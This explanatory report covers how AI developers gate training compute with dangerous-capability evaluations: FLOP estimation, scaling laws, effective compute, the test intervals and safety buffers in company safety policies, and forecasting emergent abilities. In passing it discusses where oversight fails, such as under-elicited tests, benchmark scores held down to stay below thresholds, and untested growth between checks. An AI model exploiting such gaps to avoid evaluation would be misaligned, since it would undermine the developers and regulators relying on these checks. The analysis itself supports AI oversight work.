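# Which evaluations should gate each tenfold increase in AI training compute

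## Training compute and the idea of gating it with tests

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers have increased it enormously because larger training runs have tended to produce more able models, and since 2023 some companies and governments have tied safety duties to it. They reason that a model trained with far more compute than its predecessors may have new abilities, some of them dangerous, so someone should test it before work continues. A gate is a rule that training, internal use or release may not proceed until the developer has run specified tests and acted on the results. A tenfold increase in compute is a convenient but mathematically arbitrary point at which to require these tests.

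### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures speed. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens the compute behind a model to the distance a car has traveled; in that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP a week. At that pace, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 5,300 chips ten weeks. Real runs take longer because chips rarely sustain their top speed.

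An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, such as the increase from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing for the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. Their estimate assumes a chip rental price they call optimistic and excludes staff and experiments. Between 2010 and May 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 17 to 20 months.

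A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes six operations per parameter per token, a rule of thumb still in use. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments that make up its training text. Two of the six operations go into making a prediction, and the other four go into working out how the parameter should change. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, announced in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but applies only 80 billion of them to any one token, and it trained on 50 trillion tokens, according to *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026). By this rule, its training took six times 80 billion times 50 trillion operations, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The run used 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38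 days, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

### What the computation buys

That run was pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes it as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. The later stages, called post-training, shape the model for tasks. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on an earlier model, describes the full sequence. Pretraining used 30 trillion tokens, and a "mid-training" phase of 3.55 trillion more emphasized science, math and code. Microsoft then ran thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens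 whatever earned a good score. It did this separately for three specialist versions and merged them. Before reinforcement learning, the model had broad knowledge but no training in how to behave or how to see a long task through.

People disagree about whether to count post-training compute. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining when they wrote in 2024. That figure is probably a poor guide to models trained with reinforcement learning on the scale Microsoft describes. The EU AI Act counts all compute used to enhance a model's capabilities before release.

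Developers track pretraining by its loss, the model's average prediction error on data held back from training. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one quarter gives 1.39, and certainty gives zero. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

Regulators became interested in compute because loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss follows power laws, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under their law for compute, which assumes a well-chosen model size and enough data, each tenfold increase cuts loss by about 11 percent.

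Later versions of the law add a floor: L(C) = E + A × C^(−α). Here C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and researchers estimate A and α from actual training runs. For the family of models that led up to MAI-Base-2, Microsoft's fit is L = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10^22)^(−0.177). That gives a loss of 0.885 at 10^24 FLOP, 0.822 at 10^25 and 0.780 at 10^26. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss above the floor, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before while requiring ten times as much compute.

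Developers can fit such a law to many small, cheap runs and forecast the loss of a big one before paying for it, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains. Bu and colleagues forecast the final loss of the MAI-Base-2 run to within 0.3 percent by combining Microsoft's formula with the loss curves of the smaller models and three early readings from the run itself. But the law is a regularity observed over a certain range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating it as a universal theorem, because the slope differs from one setting to another. The loss also doesn't show what a model can do, so a loss of 0.822 can't tell developers whether the model can write working malware.

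A model's capabilities depend on how training compute is used as well as how much is used. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on four times as much data with the same compute budget. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tasks, a difference that could not have been predicted from their FLOP counts.

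Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. It is the amount of compute an older method would have needed to get the same result. To calculate it, Microsoft AI fits a loss curve to its baseline method, finds the compute at which that curve reaches the new model's loss, and divides that by the compute the new model used. A ratio of 1.3 means the baseline would have needed 30 percent more compute, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would have an effective compute of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

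The ratio can be far larger. Magic, a company that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the Chinese base model DeepSeek V4 Pro with roughly a fiftieth of the FLOP. The multiple was 48 on private code, 45 on research papers and 127 on math problems. A model's effective compute therefore depends on both the older method it is compared with and the test data.

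### The parts of a gate

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute above which duties apply. The EU AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP, so a company that trained its last model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and plans to train its next with 2 × 10^26 owes those duties for both models.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. For example, a company might give a new model to one group of people with no biology training, give a second group only a search engine, and compare how well each group plans a hazardous laboratory procedure. The company would also need a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become obligatory. Here, that might be the point where novices with the model plan as well as trained biologists. The gate is the rule that no customer gets the model until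 the company has run the comparison and, if the novices did that well, put the stronger safeguards in place.

Heim and Koessler would use compute thresholds to decide which models get a close look, and capability thresholds to decide what safeguards a model needs. Compute is easy to measure but only a crude sign of danger, while capability results are harder to obtain but more telling. They would allow a few precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They cite as precedent the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before doing a full ecological assessment.

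### Why compute became the trigger

Ideally, a regulator would measure danger directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any workable threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured. Compute is easy to measure because it is a single number, and a developer planning a run that costs millions of dollars has to estimate it in advance anyway. That estimate lets a company take precautions early, such as tightening security before there is a valuable model to steal. Capability tests, by contrast, need a model to test, and the number of users is unknown until after release.

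The expense of training also limits who a compute rule affects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a rule that starts at high compute leaves startups and universities alone. Compute is also harder to game than a benchmark score. A developer could hold down a score without making the model much weaker, but using less compute with the same training method would make the model less capable.

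Outsiders can in principle check the training compute figure, because a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design. But as of April 2026, the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that dangerous-capability evaluations do not address failure modes that nobody has thought of. This is perhaps the best reason to keep a compute trigger even where good tests exist, since a compute threshold triggers scrutiny of a model whether or not anyone guessed correctly what to look for.

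The case for gating training compute with tests depends on the fact that compute and ability have historically risen together. Whether compute also tracks risk is more contested. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found researchers split between those who support compute thresholds, those who would avoid them, and those who would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

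The idea entered company policy and law within a few weeks in 2023. In September of that year, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied rounds of testing to growth in effective compute. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks over the following eight months. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to report to the government, including on the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm). The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold the same year, but the governor vetoed it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025, but *Beyond Training* (2026) still describes compute thresholds as broadly established in the regulatory practice of advanced economies. In November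 2026, Pachocki proposed a different kind of gate, in a passage quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He asks developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone.

### Four premises

A gate on compute rests on a chain of four premises: more compute brings more ability, more ability brings more risk, tests detect the risk in time, and someone acts on the result. Each can fail while the others hold, so each has to face its own evidence in turn. The chain is also weaker than any of its links. If every premise had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all four would hold together only about 66 percent of the time. (The 90 percent is purely for illustration.)

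More training compute lowers a model's loss, and lower loss tends to go with better performance on tasks. Loss falls smoothly, but performance on a particular task may not improve smoothly with it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and that scores then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Such surprises are much of the reason for having a gate, and the gate has to cope with them.

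More capable models are riskier partly because many of their abilities are dual-use. A model that finds security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. More people also rely on a more capable model, so its failures can do more harm. But Heim and Koessler point out that the danger also depends on how many people want to do harm, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope. The same test score could therefore be alarming one year and tolerable a few years later, once defenses have improved.

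Detection is difficult because a test shows only what a model did under the test's conditions. Some abilities appear only after fine-tuning or with better prompts, and a developer who skips that work will underestimate what the model can do. Timing is a separate problem, because even a sound test comes too late to guard against public misuse if it finishes after release. A test just before release is still late for theft or misuse by the company's own staff, which can both happen earlier.

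The last premise is that people and institutions will act on a bad result. Someone with the authority to stop a training run has to decide beforehand which result would require stopping it, and then accept the delay, possibly while a competitor continues training.

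## Measuring the increase and spacing the tests

A developer that gates each tenfold increase has to compare the training compute of its new model with that of the last model it tested. The comparison is simple if the developer built both models the same way, and it gets harder as methods change. The developer also has to decide how often to test as compute grows. The first company policies set the intervals at twofold, fourfold and sixfold increases.

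### Counting the operations

The rule of six operations per parameter per token is easiest to apply to a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Meta published the figures for one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024. The rule gives an estimate of 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion training tokens, or 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta's own total was 3.8 × 10^25. The largest Llama 2 model, from 2023, had 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Estimated training compute therefore increased about 45-fold, or 1.65 orders of magnitude, between the two models.

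Someone who doesn't know the number of tokens can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the speed each chip sustained. Each method is a check on the other. To reach 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 38 days, each of the 16,000 chips used to train Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 must have averaged about 460 trillion operations a second. That is faster than an A100's peak speed, so the published figures are consistent only if Microsoft used a faster chip.

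Deciding which operations to include is harder. The rule covers pretraining. In reinforcement learning the model also generates long attempts at each task, and each token it generates takes about two operations per parameter, even if the developer discards the attempt. Suppose a company's last model took 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 1 percent more for post-training. Its next model takes 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and the same amount again for reinforcement learning. Pretraining compute has grown 2.5 times and total compute almost five times. A policy that requires tests at every fourfold increase would require them here if it counted total compute, but not if it counted only pretraining, so it has to specify in advance which compute to count and use the same method for both models.

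### Estimating effective compute

A count of operations doesn't capture improvements in method. If a developer uses three times as many operations, and its new methods get 3.3 times as much out of each one, the new model should perform like one trained the old way with about ten times the compute, even though the count has only tripled.

The developer has to infer the 3.3 from the old method's loss curve. Suppose a company with Microsoft's fitted curve as its baseline spends 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a run with new methods and reaches a loss of 0.780, the loss the curve predicts for 10^26 FLOP. The run's effective compute is then 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the older model's 10^25 and 3.3 times what the company spent. Because the curve is so flat, misjudging the loss by 0.3 percent would throw off the estimate of effective compute by roughly a sixth.

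The companies that wrote effective compute into their policies did not agree on a definition. Anthropic (2023) described it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, and proposed to track it through measures such as loss on a test set. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024, Google DeepMind used scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one number. OpenAI used the term in 2023 without defining it. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic planned to track performance during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets related to dangerous abilities, such as coding and science. It called the right method an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

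Two laboratories could therefore examine the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold. A laboratory whose old methods were poor will measure a larger gain from new ones. A laboratory that gave math more weight in its test data would also, on Magic's figures, report more effective compute for an identical model. The gain may also depend on scale. If a new method makes loss fall more steeply as compute grows, its advantage increases in larger runs, so a multiple measured on small runs will be too low for a large one.

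Post-training also causes disagreement, because loss measured at the end of pretraining doesn't include gains from later stages. Anthropic had no metric for those gains in 2025 and counted calendar months instead.

### The first intervals

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months.

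OpenAI chose a shorter step that December. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to running evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. That included whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework's time limit applied to reports, which the team in charge had to send to OpenAI's leadership and board every month, although either could change that schedule.

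Google DeepMind chose to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that 6x corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This is consistent with training compute being proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, since a developer who increases both by the same factor needs √6, or about 2.4, times as many parameters. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming" to keep to this schedule. *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* objects that an aim is not a commitment.

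The companies needed time limits because better fine-tuning, prompts or tools can make a model more capable after pretraining ends. Anthropic adopted its three-month rule to catch such gains. The time limits would usually have triggered a test before the growth in compute did. Training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year up to 2024, and at that rate a 4x increase takes ten to twelve months. Better methods shorten that, but effective compute would have to grow 256-fold a year to increase 4x every three months.

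In a hypothetical example, a company has just tested a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. It then trains a larger model with the same methods, using 10^26 FLOP over 100 days at a constant rate of 10^24 FLOP per day. The table shows when each compute rule would require a test, ignoring the time limits and any test at the end of training.

| First policy | Compute interval | Time limit | Tests due during the run | Growth from last test to day 100 | Stated buffer |
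|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | more than 2x | monthly reports | days 20, 40 and 80 | 1.25x | none |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 3 months | day 40 | 2.5x | 6x |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning | day 60 | 1.7x | 6x |

The 6x rule leaves less untested growth at day 100 than the 4x rule only because this run happens to stop at tenfold. If the run continued, untested growth under the 6x rule could reach almost sixfold before the next test. The interval is best read as a limit on how much compute can grow between tests. On Microsoft's curve, a 2x step removes 12 percent of the loss above the floor, a 4x step 22 percent, a 6x step 27 percent and a full tenfold step about a third. Under the 6x rule, most of the improvement from a tenfold increase can therefore come between two tests.

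A test on day 40 is also less informative than a test of a finished model. The half-trained model has had no fine-tuning, and Anthropic warned that performance might not rise linearly with compute in the middle of a run. The company promised to fine-tune such models for the tests and relied on its safety buffer to cover the remaining error.

### Why the buffer must exceed the interval

A safety buffer is the margin between the test result that triggers action and the ability that would be dangerous. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both set theirs at 6x effective compute. They intended to design warning tests that would trigger action when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model.

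The buffer has to allow for a test that comes just too early. Suppose models become dangerous at an effective compute of D, the buffer is a factor of b, and the company tests each time effective compute grows by a factor of k. Models begin to trip the warning tests at D/b. If the company tests a model just below that point, it finds nothing, and its next test comes at k × D/b. The model is still below D then only if k is smaller than b, and the remaining margin is a factor of b/k.

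Suppose models become dangerous at 6 × 10^26 FLOP and start to trip the warning tests at 10^26. If the last test came just before 10^26, Anthropic's 4x interval puts the next one at just under 4 × 10^26, which leaves a margin of 1.5x before the danger point. Google DeepMind's 6x interval puts it at just under 6 × 10^26, which leaves almost no margin. Google DeepMind did say it would choose warning tests that it was confident a model would trip before coming within 6x of danger, so in practice models might have tripped them earlier. But its stated numbers included no allowance for the time that testing takes.

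Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely during the tests. In the worst case consistent with a clean test at 10^25 FLOP, the model in the 100-day run becomes dangerous just above 6 × 10^25 FLOP, on day 60. The next test is due on day 40, so the company has twenty days to complete it and decide what to do. By 2025 Anthropic thought that a full round of testing, including the decision, should ideally take about a month. A company working at that speed would have to pause the run, slow it down or start the tests earlier.

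A gate at every tenfold increase would need a buffer of more than 10x, or 15x with the same slack that Anthropic allowed itself. At 15x, the warning tests would have to be triggered by a model with a fifteenth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. Such sensitive tests would probably raise many false alarms, and investigating each one takes time. Testing in stages can reduce the work. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed its staff to start with a simple multiple-choice test and to run the thorough version only if the model did well. A developer could run the simple test at every 2x or 4x increase and the full set at each tenfold increase, but this works only if the simple test reliably identifies the models that need the full set.

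All of this assumes that a developer can translate a 6x buffer into a test score, which requires knowing how the score will change as compute grows. Anthropic found that it did not know this. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, the company reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the 6x buffer and had relied on past observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but conceded that it might later need quantitative predictions.

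Anthropic dropped the 6x figure that same month. According to the changelog in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to confidently predict the precise buffer required. Instead of using a fixed margin, the company would informally estimate how further training and research might change the results.

### A large gain below the trigger

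The interval arithmetic also depends on effective compute tracking the abilities that matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, called this into question. It solved 64 percent of the problems on an internal coding test in which a model has to fix a bug or add a feature to existing software. Claude 3 Opus, released three months earlier, had solved 38 percent. Yet the new model was less than 4x ahead in effective compute, so the compute rule did not require a full round of tests. Anthropic assessed its capabilities anyway.

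The two measurements are compatible. Loss on a broad test set summarizes performance over many kinds of text, so it can improve modestly while performance on a particular task improves a lot. Post-training is a plausible cause of the difference, since it can teach a model to work through a programming problem without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. The two scores alone can't show whether post-training was the cause.

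One coding test is weak evidence that the 4x interval was too wide for every kind of risk. The jump also didn't make the model dangerous in Anthropic's view, since almost a year later the company still considered ASL-2, its basic level of safeguards, sufficient for all its models. A similar jump would matter more in a model already close to a capability threshold. If that model became much better at attacking computer networks, a company that relied on the compute rule alone could miss the change.

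Anthropic's later wording makes such a miss less likely. By May 2025 its policy required a full assessment whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last model fully assessed, defined as an improvement worth 4x or more in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation work. The official in charge of the policy could also order an assessment at any time. Because the 4x now referred to performance in relevant domains such as coding, a large gain on coding tests would count more directly than under a general measure of loss.

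The interval could also shrink near a threshold. If an assessment put a model just below one, that official could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were ready. In 2023, Anthropic had similarly suggested that more dangerous capability levels might justify tests at every 2x. A tenfold gate could also use wide intervals while models are far from any threshold and narrower ones as they approach it.

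### From compute multiples to dates and releases

Anthropic had lengthened its time limit from three months to six in October 2024, after finding that the shorter limit led its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. The round of evaluations before the change had finished three days late, and Anthropic said the delay had allowed better elicitation. It also admitted that some evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Without such techniques, tests can underestimate a model, and running them at short intervals is then of little use.

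By early 2026 Anthropic was also using a simple comparison between models to decide when a sabotage risk report was due. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. In February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explained that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgments involved were more subjective than it would like.

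The same month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, removing the 4x trigger and the company's unilateral commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, what dangers they pose and what protections are in place. Between reports, the company must publish an additional analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models.

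Anthropic argued for a looser policy by saying that AI was developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold. It preferred to require a strong argument for safety and leave open how a developer would make that argument.

Anthropic had issued four more revisions by July 2026. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 did not change the schedule, and version 3.3 refined the rules for analyses between reports. Under version 3.4, a Risk Report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so that its staff could be thorough without having to add very recent developments at short notice. It gave much the same reason for lengthening the test interval in 2024.

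These rules set deadlines for publishing an analysis but no fixed interval for the tests behind it. If Anthropic releases a model the day after a report's cutoff date, and the model is not significantly more capable than its predecessors, about seven months can pass before a Risk Report has to cover it. The company does publish a separate system card with new models. For a model in internal use, the 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly higher, and its staff may already be using the model by then. Under the 4x rule, anyone with the effective-compute figures could calculate when the next analysis was due. Outsiders can't do so under this policy because it doesn't put a number on "significantly".

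Anthropic still uses effective compute to describe the pace of progress. One of its thresholds concerns AI that doubles the rate at which AI improves. In Anthropic's example, the baseline is a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x, for a 9x "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81x. Under the old rule, a company at the baseline pace would have reached a 4x trigger about every seven and a half months. At the doubled pace, it would have reached one in less than four months, while a Risk Report could still be six months away.

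Google DeepMind moved toward release as its main trigger for assessment. In the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it commits to a full assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model outside the company, except for low-risk deployments such as those to a few trusted testers. For a later version of the same model, it first checks whether capabilities have materially increased. It does this at the end of a post-training run, using the model's origin, its size, the types of data it handles and its benchmark scores. If the increase could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk, it carries out a new assessment.

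Size remains one piece of evidence in that check, but the 6x interval is gone. Google DeepMind still keeps a buffer by setting alert thresholds that should warn of danger before the next full assessment, and it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. But without a stated interval, nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation of k against b.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The new version covered every frontier model that OpenAI planned to release, as well as agents it used only internally if they substantially advanced the frontier of capability. The announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, refers to "scalable evaluations" and the need to make sure that they measure the right things. Tests that a company can repeat cheaply suit a trigger based on releases, since a developer may update a model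 many times between large pretraining runs.

The shift happened partly because pretraining now accounts for less of the progress. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in early 2025, Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* reported that a year earlier most safety research had focused on what models could do at the pretraining stage. A compute multiple suits that focus, but it works less well when a company can make one pretrained model much more capable through months of reinforcement learning.

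As of mid-2026, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind set a compute multiple for its tests, though both had done so two years earlier. Both companies adopted safety policies early and are not representative of the whole industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies by March 2025. Some laws, including the EU AI Act, still use fixed compute thresholds.

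A release-based trigger catches improvements that a compute count would miss, such as the one in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on its own it doesn't limit how far a model can grow before anyone tests it. If a company trained straight from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP and tested only before release, compute would have grown a hundredfold since its last test. Testing at every 4x increase would have meant three tests along the way.

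## Forecasting what a larger model will be able to do

Developers can forecast a larger model's loss, but a gate depends on what the model will be able to do. The better they can predict its capabilities, the less they have to rely on tests to reveal unexpected ones. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how predictable capabilities are.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay close to chance as compute grows, then climb steeply. The paper collects dozens of examples, including the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic and results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than chance on MMLU, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better.

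A test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a forecaster could wrongly conclude that a type of model can't do a task. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, scored no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, without the main changes they had suggested. PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3, and scored well above chance.

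*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. It found that over 92 percent of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for getting closer to the right answer. One gives a point only if the model's answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely.

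Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and a mistake in any step spoils the answer. The chance of a fully correct answer is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power. A model with per-step accuracy of 0.80 solves 11 percent of the problems, one with 0.90 solves 35 percent, and one with 0.95 solves 60 percent. Raising per-step accuracy by less than a fifth, from 0.80 to 0.95, therefore increases the share of problems solved more than fivefold.

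The same arithmetic explains the flat part of the graph. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.60 solves 0.6 percent of the problems, so it will more likely than not score zero on a test of 100 problems. A developer could easily mistake that score for a complete lack of ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked both effects on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the small models did better than chance. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition models, which nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities, by requiring a model to classify several images correctly in a row.

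They claimed only that some of the reported jumps were probably artifacts, and did not rule out real ones. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still flat, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

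### Dangerous tasks and partial credit

A common reply is that harm itself can be all-or-nothing. An intruder either gets into a network or doesn't, and someone who gets nine of ten steps right may produce no toxin at all. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about scoring, noting that the measure policymakers care about may be fundamentally discontinuous.

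The reply is correct about the harm, but the harm may still be predictable. In the ten-step example, a developer who measures the accuracy of each step can see it rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and calculate how often the complete attack would succeed at 0.95. The developer can forecast from step accuracy and still set its capability threshold in terms of complete attacks.

This calculation is sensitive to small forecasting errors. If the developer forecasts a per-step accuracy of 0.90 and the true figure is between 0.88 and 0.92, the success rate could be anywhere from 28 to 43 percent. Uneven accuracy across steps causes larger errors. A model that gets nine steps right 99 percent of the time and the tenth only 5 percent of the time has an average accuracy of almost 0.90, which suggests a success rate of 33 percent, but its true success rate is under 5 percent. If a person using the model can do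 the hard step without help, the rate rises to 91 percent.

Many dangerous tasks also allow retries. If an attacker can tell when a step has failed and retry it once, a per-step accuracy of 0.80 becomes 0.96, and the ten-step success rate rises from 11 to 66 percent. An attacker who can't retry single steps but can repeat the whole attack 20 times, with independent results, has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker may get many attempts at breaking into a poorly monitored network, while a laboratory procedure with scarce ingredients is closer to a single attempt. A forecast for a gate therefore has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets and what skills the attacker already has.

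### Jumps that survive finer scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some jumps remain under a measure that gives partial credit, so scoring isn't the whole explanation. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or the number of tokens they were trained on.

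On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and math word problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. For the two exam sets, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This probability can rise gradually, but it showed a similar threshold.

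A threshold in loss would be useful to a forecaster because developers can predict loss. Suppose a company using Microsoft's fitted curve knew that some dangerous ability appeared at a loss of 0.80. The curve reaches that level at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is day 30 of the 100-day run in the earlier example. If the true threshold were 0.79, just 0.01 lower, the ability would not appear until 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, on day 52, about three weeks later.

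The company wouldn't know the threshold until some model had crossed it. It couldn't borrow a figure from elsewhere, because loss depends on the test text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. The threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found, for example, isn't comparable with Microsoft's figures. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss remains a good guide to ability across changes in scale and architecture as long as the pretraining data stay the same, but companies often change their data between generations. The same caveat applies to OpenAI's claim that new abilities follow its published loss curve.

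Averages can hide progress too. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that on some tests, as models grow, performance on hard questions falls and then rises, while performance on easy questions rises, dips, and then rises steadily. These patterns cancel out for a while, so the overall score hardly changes until performance on the easy questions starts to improve again, when it begins to rise sharply. A developer who plotted the two groups separately might get some warning of that rise.

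### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Many automated tests use multiple-choice questions. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tracked individual questions from 12 benchmarks across five model families to find where a predictable quantity turns into an unpredictable score.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct answer, among everything it could have written, rose closely with training compute. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. That fell to about 40 percent of the questions when the measure was the correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed options only. Converting the shares into right-or-wrong scores weakened the relationship further.

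To forecast a multiple-choice score, a developer would have to predict the probabilities a model will assign to the wrong options as well as the correct one, and the probabilities of the wrong options vary widely as models grow. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the correct one and 0.01 to the wrong one. A larger model assigns them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

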